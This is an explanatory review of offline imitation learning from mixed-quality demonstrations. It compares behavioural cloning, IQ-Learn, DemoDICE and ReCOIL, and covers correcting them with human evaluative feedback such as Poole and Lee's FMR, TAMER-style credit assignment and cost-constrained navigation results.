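# Correcting offline imitation learning with evaluative feedback, and how it performs in Safety Gym environments

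## Background: imitation from recorded behaviour, and judgements of it

Offline imitation learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a simulated vehicle, on recordings of a task, with no reward signal and no chance to try actions itself. The trained agent reproduces the recorded behaviour, including the unwanted parts. One way to correct this is evaluative feedback, in which a person marks individual actions in the recordings as good or bad, and training uses these marks to make the bad actions less likely.

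Poole and Lee (2026), in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, built a navigation task that illustrates the problem. A simulated agent starts somewhere in the upper right of a walled arena and has to reach a fixed goal. The designer also wants it to follow a narrow diagonal corridor through the middle, with hazards on either side that the agent's sensors do not detect. Human operators recorded runs that follow the corridor and always reach the goal, as well as 50 runs that explore the arena and circle the goal without reaching it. An agent trained to imitate 10 of the successful runs and all 50 of the others equally will learn mostly to wander.

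In their experiments, Poole and Lee made the agent's task easier by repeating the good recordings during training until they roughly matched the wandering ones in volume. Even so, an agent trained by plain imitation on 25 good recordings and 50 wandering ones reached the goal in only 37 per cent of test episodes, and it spent an average of 42 per cent of the steps in an episode in a hazard.

### States, policies and recordings

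A *state* describes the situation at one moment; in the navigation task it consists mainly of distance readings from a simulated lidar. An *action* is a move the agent can make. A *policy*, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A *demonstration* is a trajectory recorded for the agent to imitate.

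In reinforcement learning the environment also emits a *reward* $r(s,a)$ at every step, and the agent learns to maximise the *return*, a sum that counts later rewards for less:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t),\qquad 0\le\gamma\le 1.$$

A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, rewards, the discount factor $\gamma$ and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

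In imitation learning, the learner does not see the reward. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define success as a small gap in expected return between the learned policy and the policy that produced the recordings. They stress that the recorded policy is arbitrary and need not be optimal. This matters for mixed recordings, because a learned policy can meet this definition and still perform poorly if the recorded policy does.

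Training is *online* if the agent acts in the environment while it learns, and *offline* if it learns only from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Offline training suits tasks where trial and error is dangerous or slow, but the agent never sees the results of its own actions during training.

The file has two parts. *Aligned demonstrations*, $D^E$, show the behaviour the designer wants (the $E$ stands for "expert", the usual term in the literature). *Imperfect demonstrations*, $D^I$, mix wanted and unwanted behaviour. A data ratio of 10-50 means 10 aligned demonstrations and 50 imperfect ones. The *overlap* between the two parts is the extent to which they share stretches of behaviour. Most of the wandering runs pass through the middle of the arena, so overlap with the corridor route is high. Poole and Lee's second route, which follows the right-hand wall and then the bottom wall, has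 low overlap because few of the wandering runs go that way.

### Behavioural cloning copies whatever is frequent

The simplest imitation method is *behavioural cloning*. It treats each recorded pair of state and action as a question with its answer, and adjusts the policy to make the recorded answers probable. The loss is the average negative log-likelihood over the whole file $D$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\pi)=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

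Every recorded step carries the same weight, whoever produced it and however badly the run ended. Suppose action $a$ follows state $s$ in the file $n(s,a)$ times. The terms of the loss that involve $s$ are then proportional to $-\sum_a n(s,a)\log\pi(a\mid s)$, and the policy that minimises them is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{n(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}n(s,a')}.$$

The best possible clone reproduces the frequencies in the data. If all 60 recordings pass the mouth of the corridor, and 10 go in while 50 turn away, the clone goes in with probability 1/6. On a route with three such forks, it gets through all of them about once in 216 attempts. Including each aligned recording five times makes the two choices equally likely at each fork, but the clone still completes the route only one time in eight. These figures are only approximate for a neural network, because exact states seldom recur and the network treats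 similar states alike, but it still tends to follow the majority.

Repetition is also limited because it adds weight but no new states. On the wall-hugging route, Poole and Lee cut the aligned demonstrations from 50 to 25 to 10, using repetition to make up the volume. Cloning's misalignment rate (the share of steps in an episode that break the designer's constraint) still rose from 0.31 to 0.39 to 0.44.

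Some versions of cloning predict a numerical command instead of a probability for each action, and they fail differently on mixed data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that a squared-error loss favours the mean of conflicting demonstrations. If half the recordings steer left round a pillar and half steer right, the average command leads straight into it. Poole and Lee avoid this by dividing the action space into discrete choices.

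More training does not fix these problems. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that a learner that perfectly imitates flawed demonstrations will reproduce their flaws.

### Distribution shift

Behavioural cloning can go wrong even when every recording is good. The policy trains on the states its demonstrators visited, but once it runs, its own actions determine which states come next. One small error may take it to a state no demonstration covers, where it has little basis for choosing its next action. This mismatch between the states it trained on and the states it reaches is called *distribution shift*, or covariate shift.

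*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a driving example. In recordings of human drivers, the best predictor of braking now is having braked a moment ago. A clone that relies on this predictor scores well on held-out recordings. But on the road, once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking because it has just braked, and the car stays stopped.

The classic estimate of how a clone's errors accumulate comes from a paper by Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell, and was the starting point for the later *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). If the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the demonstrator's states, and errors have no consequences, the expected number of mistakes in an episode of $T$ steps is $T\epsilon$. But the chance of at least one mistake is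 up to about $T\epsilon$, and after it every remaining step may be wrong too, so the expected number of mistakes can grow as $T^2\epsilon$. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes instead of 0.1. As a remedy, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, which runs the learner, collects the expert's action for each state the learner reached, adds these to the data and trains again. DAgger can't be used in offline training, because it requires both an environment to run in and an expert available to label new states.

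Researchers disagree about how bad the problem is in practice. Spencer and colleagues found that naive cloning did very well on the standard benchmarks of the time. They attributed this to the benchmarks being too easy, because the policy class could represent the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues later showed that when cloning uses the log-likelihood loss, the number of recordings needed grows only linearly with episode length, provided the expert is deterministic and one policy serves all time steps. For experts who act at random, quadratic growth can be unavoidable. Recordings from people doing different things seem closer to the second case, so the linear result may not apply to mixed data.

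Distribution shift is also a reason to keep imperfect demonstrations. Spencer and colleagues' bound on cloning error is smaller when the demonstrator has at least occasionally visited the states the learner will reach. Fifty wandering runs cover far more of the arena than ten tidy ones, but the actions they record in the extra states are often the wrong ones to copy.

### Four things a person can tell an agent

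People can supply information about wanted behaviour in several forms, and much of the disagreement between methods is about which form to use.

| Signal | What the person supplies | In the navigation task |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A full trajectory to imitate | Steering the agent down the corridor to the goal |
| Reward | A number for each step, which the agent sums over time | 1 on reaching the goal, 0 elsewhere |
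| Preference | A ranking of two trajectories | "The second run was better than the first" |
| Evaluation | A verdict on one action in one state | "Turning off here was bad" |

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, formalise several of these. A rating maps a piece of behaviour to a number, while a comparison maps two pieces to "better", "worse" or "equal". A related taxonomy, *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), calls ratings absolute and comparisons relative. In that taxonomy, the behaviour judged can be anything from a single action to a whole episode. Poole and Lee's evaluative feedback applies to single actions, where $h(s,a)$ is $+1$ for good, $-1$ for bad and $0$ for no comment.

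An evaluation and a reward both attach a number to a state and an action, but an evaluation also takes into account where the action is likely to lead. In the table above, entering the corridor earns no reward because the goal is still some way off, but a person watching would call it a good move. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built their TAMER system on this observation. They treat the trainer's signal as a direct label on recent behaviour, and their agent picks the action with the highest predicted label without adding up future labels. They also give a practical reason to prefer judging to demonstrating: someone who could never fly a simulated helicopter can still tell whether it is flying well.

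*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) models human feedback as an *advantage*, meaning how much better or worse an action is than what the agent's current policy would achieve. Under this model, a trainer can praise an action early on but respond neutrally to the same action later, once the agent has improved.

Preferences have a weakness of their own. Take two runs of 100 steps, neither of which reaches the goal. Run A spends 20 steps in hazards and run B spends 60. Anyone asked to choose will choose A, and a method that learns from the answer will make A's behaviour more likely, although A is a failure by the designer's standard. The standard statistical model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, has the same gap built in. In its simplest form it gives

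$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}},$$

where $R$ is the total estimated reward of a run. Only the difference matters. Scores of $-20$ and $-60$ fit the person's answer exactly as well as scores of $+40$ and $0$, so the comparison cannot reveal whether A was acceptable. A person judging single actions would have marked A's 20 hazard steps as bad.

This does happen with real raters. In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026), people compared pairs of driving trajectories seen from above. In one scenario both trajectories missed their target, and the raters still split 15 to 6.

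Comparing a wandering run with one known to be aligned gives some information about the absolute standard. Metz and colleagues turn demonstrations into preferences in much this way, by ranking them above random behaviour. Poole and Lee's conclusion that preferences are fundamentally insufficient where behaviour has to be precise therefore seems too strong. The pairs do have to be chosen carefully, because random pairs from a dataset made up mostly of failures will mostly compare one failure with another.

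### Cost, and limits on it

A designer who can write down a constraint has another option. A *cost* is a number the environment emits when the agent breaks a stated constraint, such as entering a hazard or exceeding a speed limit, and it is separate from the reward. The *constrained Markov decision process* adds such costs to the ordinary kind. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, allow several costs, each with its own limit. With a single cost $c$ and limit $b$ the problem is

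$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b.$$

A policy that stays within the limit is *feasible*, and the aim is to find the feasible policy with the highest return. The limit applies to the expected total, so a policy can occasionally break the constraint and still be feasible.

Published cost limits need careful reading because, as *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes, many tasks set the limit on the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode. An agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every step of a 1,000-step episode has an undiscounted total of 1,000, but a discounted total of just under 100 with $\gamma=0.99$. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the undiscounted sum in the offline version of the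 problem, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset that records the reward and cost of every step, neither of which is included in imitation learning data.

Poole and Lee use cost mainly for evaluation. Their misalignment rate is the number of steps that incur a cost divided by the length of the episode, and no imitation method in their study optimises against it directly. A person provides the judgements in the navigation task, but in the locomotion tasks a program generates the negative labels from the cost signal, so those labels and the misalignment rate are based on the same signal.

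### Doing the task and doing it as wanted

A policy can do well on return and badly on cost, or the reverse. Poole and Lee use *aptitude* for competence at the task, which return measures, and reserve *alignment* for adherence to the wanted behaviour.

Neither return nor cost means much without the other, as SlowHop, one of their locomotion tasks, shows. A one-legged robot should hop forward below a speed limit, and its aligned demonstrations break the limit in about 1 per cent of steps. A clone trained on 25 of these and 50 imperfect demonstrations, most of them too fast, earned a return 26 per cent higher than the aligned demonstrations, but it broke the limit in 51 per cent of steps. An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by standing still on safe ground, where it never incurs a cost but never reaches a goal.

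Two quantities from information theory help describe how a correction changes a policy. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, measures how far a probability distribution $p$ is from another distribution $q$, and is zero only when the two are identical. The *entropy* of a policy in a given state, $-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$, measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. It is zero when the policy always picks the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely.

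Feedback Manipulation Regularization (FMR), which Poole and Lee introduced in July 2026, most directly combines imitation from recorded behaviour with human judgements of that behaviour. It takes an ordinary imitation loss over aligned and imperfect demonstrations and adds a penalty, derived from a KL divergence, that lowers the probability of actions a person has judged bad. It needs no reward and no further interaction with the environment. It is still unclear how much these judgements reduce misalignment when aligned demonstrations are scarce, and how they affect task success. It is also unclear whether the same effort would achieve more if the labels were used as rewards or preferences, or if the imperfect recordings were discarded.

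## Imitation algorithms for demonstrations of mixed quality

FMR's results depend partly on which imitation algorithm it corrects. Poole and Lee combined it with behavioural cloning and three more elaborate algorithms: IQ-Learn (2021), DemoDICE (2022) and ReCOIL (2023). IQ-Learn treats every demonstration as worth copying. DemoDICE and ReCOIL are designed for a small aligned set and a larger imperfect one, and use the aligned set to determine how heavily to copy each part of the imperfect set. In Poole and Lee's experiments, all four algorithms train on the pooled data, $D^U=D^E\cup D^I$.

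### IQ-Learn

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward under which recorded behaviour would be optimal. Many versions train a reward model and a policy against each other, which is often unstable. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) replaces both with a single function.

That function is a *Q-function*, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. IQ-Learn uses the "soft" kind, which includes a bonus for entropy, so that the best policy spreads its probability over several actions. With a finite set of actions, the Q-function fixes both the policy and the value $V$ of each state:

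$$\pi_Q(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}},\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}.$$

It also implies a reward. Since $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$, the reward is $r=Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$. If entering the corridor has a Q-value of 2 and leads to a state with value 1.5, then with $\gamma=0.99$ the implied reward is about 0.5.

Offline, with one common choice of regulariser, training minimises

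$$\mathcal{L}_{IQ}(Q)=-\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[Q(s,a)-V(s)\big]+c\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s'))^2\big],\qquad c>0.$$

The first term is the behavioural cloning loss in another form, because $Q(s,a)-V(s)$ equals $\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)$. The second term, which plain cloning lacks, penalises large implied rewards and links the value of each state to the value of the next.

This works well on good data. Garg and colleagues' offline version matched the expert on Acrobot, a small task of swinging up a jointed arm, after a single demonstration. But as Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dual RL*, the formulation offers no natural way to include a second, worse dataset. Given the pooled file, IQ-Learn treats the 50 wandering runs as more expert behaviour and fits a reward under which circling the goal pays. On both navigation routes, Poole and Lee's IQ-Learn agent reached the goal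 more often after training on 10 aligned recordings alone than on 25 aligned and 50 imperfect ones. (They abbreviate the method to IQL, which elsewhere usually means implicit Q-learning, a different algorithm.)

### Occupancy measures and density ratios

DemoDICE and ReCOIL compare policies by where they go as well as by what they do there. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits counting for less:

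$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}P(s_t=s\mid\pi).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the values sum to 1, so an occupancy measure is a probability distribution, and a KL divergence can compare two of them. An occupancy measure also determines the policy, since $\pi(a\mid s)=d^\pi(s,a)/\sum_{a'}d^\pi(s,a')$. Cloning compares actions only in the recorded states. Matching occupancy also penalises distribution shift, in which the policy drifts into states that the aligned demonstrations never visit.

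Let $d^E$ be the occupancy of the aligned recordings and $d^U$ that of the pool. The *density ratio* $d^E/d^U$ is large for steps typical of the aligned recordings and small for steps mostly from the imperfect ones. Suppose an agent at one fork can enter the corridor or turn away, and one of the 10 aligned runs turns away briefly before rejoining the route.

| | Enter | Turn away |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned recordings (10) | 9 | 1 |
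| Imperfect recordings (50) | 15 | 35 |
| Pool (60) | 24 | 36 |
| Share in aligned recordings, $d^E$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Share in pool, $d^U$ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Density ratio, $d^E/d^U$ | 2.25 | 0.17 |
| Pool count × ratio | 54 | 6 |

A policy cloned from the pool without weighting enters with probability 24/60, or 0.4. Weighting each step by its ratio raises this to 54/60, or 0.9, the same as in the aligned recordings. Each step from the 15 imperfect runs that enter now counts as much as an aligned step, while each step from the 35 that turn away counts as about a sixth of a step.

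Real tasks have too many states to count like this, so a classifier estimates the ratio. In *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025) train it to tell steps in the good set from steps in the pool. If training draws equally from both sets, an output of $c(s,a)$ gives an estimated ratio of $c/(1-c)$. An ideal classifier in the example would output 0.69 for entering and 0.14 for turning away.

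### DemoDICE

Aligned demonstrations cover only a small fraction of the possible states and actions, and algorithms that rely on them alone are very unstable offline, as Kim, Seo and colleagues argue in *DemoDICE* (2022). Their method therefore uses the imperfect recordings for coverage. Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, who build on it, state the objective in a form equivalent to

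$$\min_\pi\ D_{KL}(d^\pi\,\|\,d^E)+\lambda\,D_{KL}(d^\pi\,\|\,d^U),\qquad \lambda>0.$$

The first term pulls the policy towards the aligned behaviour. The second keeps it near the recorded data, because offline training cannot check what happens anywhere else. Splitting $\log(d^\pi/d^E)$ into $\log(d^\pi/d^U)-\log(d^E/d^U)$ turns this into

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\Big[\log\frac{d^E(s,a)}{d^U(s,a)}\Big]-(1+\lambda)\,D_{KL}(d^\pi\,\|\,d^U).$$

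DemoDICE uses the log ratio as a reward, so it is in effect reinforcement learning with a reward for resembling the aligned recordings and a penalty for leaving the data. Kim and colleagues solve it as one convex problem, which makes training more stable than in methods that train two models against each other.

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Train the classifier and compute $r(s,a)=\log(d^E/d^U)$ for each recorded step.
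2. Fit a function $\nu(s)$, which plays the part of a value function, and compute the advantage $A(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s)$.
3. Give each step the weight $w(s,a)\propto e^{A(s,a)/(1+\lambda)}$ and run weighted cloning, minimising $-\mathbb{E}_{d^U}[w(s,a)\log\pi(a\mid s)]$.

If nothing after the fork mattered, the weight would be the density ratio raised to the power $1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=1$, the policy would enter the corridor with probability 0.71 instead of 0.9, because the second term pulls it towards the pool's 0.4. This effect gets worse as the imperfect data get worse. *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* criticizes matching the whole dataset for this reason and proposes a looser constraint.

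The $\nu(s')$ term matters most away from the aligned route. In a state well off the corridor, which only wandering runs have visited, every recorded action has a low ratio, so the ratio alone gives little reason to prefer one. But if one action leads back towards the corridor, to a state whose $\nu$ is 2 higher than that of the state another action leads to, then with $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$ it gets about 2.7 times the other action's weight. The agent can therefore learn from the wandering runs how to recover from a mistake, even though none of them reaches the goal.

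### ReCOIL

The density ratio is undefined for state-action pairs that appear in the aligned recordings but not in the other data. Earlier methods therefore assume *coverage*, meaning that the suboptimal data include every state-action pair the expert visits. Adding the aligned recordings to the pool avoids division by zero, but the classifier still has to estimate a very large ratio from a handful of examples. Sikchi and colleagues note that the classifier's errors carry over into the policy.

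Their own method, ReCOIL, mixes the same imperfect data into both sides of the comparison. With $d^I$ for the occupancy of the imperfect recordings and a fixed $m$ between 0 and 1, it looks for the policy that makes

$$m\,d^\pi+(1-m)\,d^I\quad\text{match}\quad m\,d^E+(1-m)\,d^I.$$

The two are equal only when $d^\pi=d^E$, whatever the imperfect data contain. At the fork, the imperfect runs enter with frequency 0.3. With $m=\tfrac12$, the target for entering is $0.45+0.15=0.6$, and only a policy that enters with probability 0.9 meets it. If no imperfect run had entered, the ratio $d^E/d^I$ would be 0.9 divided by zero, but the mixture target would be 0.45, and the same policy would still be the only one to meet it.

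To train from recordings alone, Sikchi and colleagues convert this matching problem into a search for a score $Q$. For one choice of divergence, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\min_Q\ m\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^I,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{d^E}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}_{mix}\big[(\gamma Q(s',\pi(s'))-Q(s,a))^2\big],$$

where "mix" is the mixture of aligned and imperfect data. Minimising over $Q$ raises the score of aligned steps and lowers the score of the policy's actions in states from the imperfect data. The squared term makes each step's score close to $\gamma$ times the score of what follows. A step that leads to a high-scoring stretch ten steps later therefore inherits about 90 per cent of its score when $\gamma=0.99$, so ReCOIL can also learn routes back to the aligned behaviour. In practice the algorithm estimates the best score among recorded actions, to avoid trusting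 scores for actions nobody tried, and then runs weighted cloning with weights that grow exponentially with $Q(s,a)-V(s)$.

In these tests, each algorithm had one expert demonstration and a large set of mostly random behaviour with some expert runs mixed in. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot on which the expert scores 89, cutting the expert runs in the mixed set from 200 to 30 lowered the score of SMODICE, a classifier-based relative of DemoDICE, from 80 to 2. ReCOIL's score fell only from 80 to 77. On a two-legged walker, however, SMODICE's score did not fall, so classifier-based methods do not always fail when the mixed set contains few expert runs.

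### Why an expert label does not identify bad steps

| Algorithm | What it does with the 50 imperfect recordings |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Copies every step at full weight |
| IQ-Learn | Treats every step as expert behaviour and fits a reward to it |
| DemoDICE | Copies steps more heavily if they resemble aligned behaviour or lead to it |
| ReCOIL | Lowers scores in the states they visit, uses their transitions to pass scores back, then copies high-scoring steps |

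All four algorithms learn by making recorded actions more probable. DemoDICE and ReCOIL vary the weights, but a weight is never negative, so at most they can ignore a bad step. That is enough if the recordings also show a better action in the same state, as at the fork. If a state has only one recorded action, weighted cloning makes that action certain however small its weight, because there is no alternative to weigh it against. A neural network reduces this problem by generalising from similar states, but those may contain the same mistake. Reweighting does make a bad action less likely wherever the data contain an alternative, so Hoang and colleagues' claim that this whole family of methods cannot avoid undesirable behaviour is a little too strong.

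A further problem is that the aligned set shows what good behaviour looks like without showing how much of it the imperfect set contains. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, set this out for safe and unsafe behaviour, and the same algebra applies here. Suppose a share $\eta$ of the pool is aligned behaviour, including good stretches inside imperfect runs, and the rest comes from some unwanted behaviour $d^N$:

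$$d^U=\eta\,d^E+(1-\eta)\,d^N.$$

The recordings determine $d^U$ and $d^E$ but not $\eta$. At the fork, if $\eta=1/6$, only the 10 labelled runs are aligned, and the unwanted behaviour enters the corridor 30 per cent of the time. If $\eta=0.4$, most of the imperfect runs that enter show aligned behaviour, and the unwanted behaviour enters only 7 per cent of the time. Both values of $\eta$ fit the counts exactly. The density ratio ranks steps in the same order for both, but the data don't determine where in the ranking good steps end and bad ones begin.

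Even the ranking measures resemblance to the aligned recordings more than quality. With only 10 of these recordings, a harmless detour can look as unfamiliar as a step into a hazard. DemoDICE and ReCOIL look ahead, which helps with steps that lead back to the route but can also favour a short cut through a hazard over a longer, safe way round. The agent's observations don't show the hazards, so only the designer or a person watching the replay can tell which path is safe.

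Overlap between the imperfect demonstrations and the desired behaviour also matters, because reweighting cannot supply behaviour that nobody recorded. Poole and Lee use the same 50 imperfect runs for both of their routes, but those runs contain much less behaviour worth copying for the low-overlap route along the walls.

### Other weighting methods

Some methods skip the value function and use a classifier's output directly. *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu et al., 2022) introduced DWBC, which trains the classifier and the policy together and uses the classifier's outputs as weights in the cloning loss. Hoang and colleagues place ISW-BC in the same group. These methods are simpler, but their weights reflect how expert-like a step looks, and they don't separately calculate where it leads. *SPRINQL* (2024) uses demonstrations at several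 levels of quality instead of two, so someone has to grade the sets first.

Methods also differ in how finely they assign weights. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) gives each trajectory a single weight, which suits a file in which some runs are corrupted from end to end. It suits the wandering runs poorly, because one run may follow the corridor for half its length and then circle the goal. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) describes weighting single steps, segments or whole trajectories as alternatives. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), most existing methods work at a coarse level such as the trajectory.

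### Tests on mixed data in 2025 and 2026

Hoang and colleagues tested several of these learners on 18 datasets of simulated locomotion and manipulation. Each learner had one expert trajectory and a large unlabelled set, which in the locomotion tasks combined poor or middling behaviour with 30 expert trajectories. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the benchmark's expert scores 100, cloning the single expert trajectory averaged 2.9 and cloning the unlabelled set averaged 26.4. SMODICE averaged 21.2 and ReCOIL 56.6, while a version of Hoang and colleagues' own method limited to the same two sets averaged 78.8. Mixed data clearly help when expert data are this scarce, but an algorithm designed for them can still do worse than cloning the whole unlabelled set, as SMODICE did.

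The ReCOIL scores need some caution because they differ between papers. On half-cheetah with mostly random data, ReCOIL scored 2.0 in this comparison and 76.9 in Sikchi and colleagues' paper, which used a very similar mixture. With medium-quality data, it scored 42.5 and 76.0. Both of the lower scores are about what plain cloning of the unlabelled set achieved. The two papers' scores are much closer on the one-legged hopper. Tuning may explain the half-cheetah gap, but the gap still makes a single paper's ranking of these algorithms weak evidence of how they will do on a new task.

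Those scores measure only return, but Seo and colleagues measured both return and cost on 21 Safety Gymnasium tasks. Their learners had 10 high-performing demonstrations that might be unsafe, 10 safe ones that might be slow, and a large unlabelled set. They adapted DemoDICE to this problem in two ways, so the results don't directly apply to the original. The version that reweighted the whole unlabelled set had an average normalised return of 0.47 but stayed within the cost limit on only 10 tasks. The version that reweighted only the safe demonstrations met the limit on 18 tasks, with a return of 0.27.

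Their own method, DexDICE, uses the safe demonstrations to limit where the policy may go, without requiring it to go there equally often. It avoids having to know $\eta$ by accepting any step that scores above roughly the lowest 1 per cent of the safe demonstrations. It met the limit on 17 tasks with a return of 0.37. In separate tests with smaller datasets, it did poorly when there were only two safe demonstrations, and when only 5 per cent of the high-performing demonstrations were also safe. On a real mobile robot, it reached the goal in all 10 trials without coming too close to an obstacle. The DemoDICE variant that used the unlabelled set reached the goal in 8, but 10 trials are too few to say much about that difference.

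Other recent work does not assume that the good demonstrations have already been identified. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) estimates the quality of unlabelled demonstrators by alternating between scoring and training, but it then refines the result online, which is not possible in purely offline training. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) builds an expert set from verbal labels on individual actions. It selects stretches with at least 2, 3, 5 or 10 positive labels in a row and passes them to learners such as DWBC and DemoDICE as expert data. A negative label keeps a step out of the expert set, but the step stays in the general dataset, where DemoDICE can still copy it at a lower weight.

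## Collecting judgements and attaching them to actions

A person watching a recorded run can often tell which steps are bad, but training requires that judgement as a number attached to the right state and action. This is difficult because people react late, comment unevenly and change their standards.

### From a key press to a label

Poole and Lee replayed the 50 wandering navigation runs to a human evaluator, who was to press a "good" key when the agent followed the desired route or moved towards it, and a "bad" key when it left the route or seemed about to. Software attached each judgement to the nearest recorded state and the states just before it. The researchers left the aligned recordings unlabelled because those contained nothing to correct.

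The evaluator had to judge the same 50 runs separately for each route, because a run down the middle of the arena is good if the designer wants the agent to take the corridor and bad if the designer wants it to follow the walls. The recordings can be reused, but they must be labelled again whenever the desired behaviour changes.

When presses come close together, their labels add up. Suppose the evaluator presses "bad" twice, 200 milliseconds apart, and each press gives the preceding 600 milliseconds a full label of −1. Together the presses cover 800 milliseconds of the run, and the 400 milliseconds where they overlap get a label of −2. The evaluator can therefore mark one mistake as worse than another by pressing more than once, without a slider or a scale.

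FMR's penalty excludes steps with no press, but the imitation loss still trains the policy to copy them, so silence works as mild approval. This suits evaluators who comment mainly on mistakes, but not all do. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in which some trainers mostly praised correct actions and ignored wrong ones, others mostly punished, and some hardly responded. In another experiment it describes, researchers told trainers how the agent would interpret their silence. This changed what the trainers meant by silence, and the agent had to interpret it the same way to perform well.

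### Allowing for reaction time

People typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. The robot in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it took between 6 and 24 more actions before the trainer's judgement arrived. Attaching the judgement to the action under way when it arrived would usually credit or blame the wrong action.

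TAMER, Knox and Stone's system, handles this with a probability density $f(x)$ for the delay $x$ between an event and the response to it. If a press comes at time $t_h$, a step that ran from $t_{start}$ to $t_{end}$ gets the credit

$$c=\int_{t_h-t_{end}}^{t_h-t_{start}} f(x)\,dx,$$

which is the probability that the press refers to that step. With a density spread evenly over 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, a press at 5.0 seconds refers to something between 4.2 and 4.8 seconds. If each step lasts 0.1 seconds, six steps share the label, with a credit of 1/6 each.

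*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021), an earlier review by the same researchers, describes two ways TAMER can use these credits. One treats the press as a single training example and trains the model so that its predictions for the six steps, weighted by their credits, add up to the value of the press. The other gives each step its own target, the credit-weighted sum of all the presses that might refer to it. In this second version, quick repeated presses strengthen a label, much as they do in FMR.

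The robot study instead used its own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which shifts each label back by a fixed delay of 6 steps, about 0.2 seconds on the robot, and then gives gradually less credit to earlier steps. For ordinary labels of +1 and −1, the credit shrank by 5 per cent per step, halving about every 0.45 seconds. Credit from a special +4 label shrank so slowly that it covered minutes of earlier behaviour, and the trainer used this label to reward a whole sequence at once.

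*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested Deep COACH, a neural-network version of COACH, in Minecraft. Deep COACH instead stores short windows of behaviour that each end at a labelled step, and the label has less effect on the unlabelled steps the further back they are. Minecraft agents act much less often than the robot did, so the delay was a single step of just over a second.

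FMR uses a 600-millisecond window before the press. Poole and Lee cite TAMER for the idea, and TAMER's interval from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds has the same width. They do not specify whether their window also skips the 200 milliseconds just before the press, or how they divide the label among the steps in the window.

A window wide enough to catch a mistake may also mark correct steps as bad. Suppose the agent turns out of the corridor and the evaluator presses "bad" half a second later. A 300-millisecond window misses the turn and marks only steps after it, when the agent is already off the route. A 1,000-millisecond window catches the turn but also marks half a second of correct driving inside the corridor. Labelling errors matter most at such turning points, where Poole and Lee suspect that negative labels provide most of their benefit.

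They tested three widths on the wall-hugging route, PathBB, with ReCOIL as the imitation algorithm and a data ratio of 10-50:

| Window | Success rate | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 ms | 0.688 | 0.124 |
| 600 ms | 0.708 | 0.097 |
| 1,000 ms | 0.758 | 0.119 |

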